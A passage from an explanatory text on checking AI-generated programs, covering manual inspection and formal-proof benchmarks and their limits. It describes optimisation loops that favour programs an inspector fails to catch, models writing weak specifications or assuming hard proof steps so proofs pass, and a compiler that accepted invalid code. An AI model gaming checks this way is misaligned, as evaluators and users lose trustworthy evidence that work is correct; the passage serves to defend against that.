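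Inspection also takes time for every high-scoring variant, and may reject a correct program because it looks unusual. An automatic inspector becomes part of the evaluator, so the loop will favour programs it fails to catch. A person can discover this by reading a sample of the accepted parents, though this takes much longer per program.

### Formal proof

Proof addresses the weakness that all finite test sets share. In a proof-based benchmark, each task comes with a formal specification, and a variant must include a proof that its program meets it. A small, fixed program called a proof checker then verifies every step. The case for such benchmarks rests on three points:

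1. The proof covers every input, so storing the answers to particular tests does not help.
2. If the checker is sound, no number of attempts will get a program accepted that violates the specification. More sampling therefore doesn't lower acceptance precision.
3. The benchmark can publish its full specification, because knowing it does not help anyone pass without meeting it.

A program can meet its specification and still not do what the user wanted. For example, a specification might require every program a compiler outputs to behave as the source code specifies. A compiler that rejects every input satisfies this. Also requiring the compiler to accept all valid code rules out that compiler, but not one that accepts invalid code too, as Claude's compiler did. Each added clause, like each added test, rules out some wrong programs, but someone still has to notice that a clause is missing.

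A proof therefore covers all inputs instead of only the tested ones, but it doesn't show that the specification matches the user's intent. That match is easy to achieve for a sorting function. But if an issue never mentions what should happen to a figure's canvas after loading, a proof can't determine what should happen. Menet and colleagues describe the same limit for feedback from tests.

The gap can grow if a model writes the specification as well as the program. It is easier to prove that a program meets a weaker specification, so a loop that rewards completed proofs will favour weak specifications. Proof languages also usually let an author assume a statement without proving it, so the evaluator has to reject proofs that assume the difficult steps.

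Writing proofs takes far more work than writing tests, and some goals, such as speed on real hardware, are difficult to state formally. When a goal can be stated formally, a developer can check the specification the way Ma and colleagues check a test suite, by collecting programs known to be wrong and confirming that the specification excludes each one.
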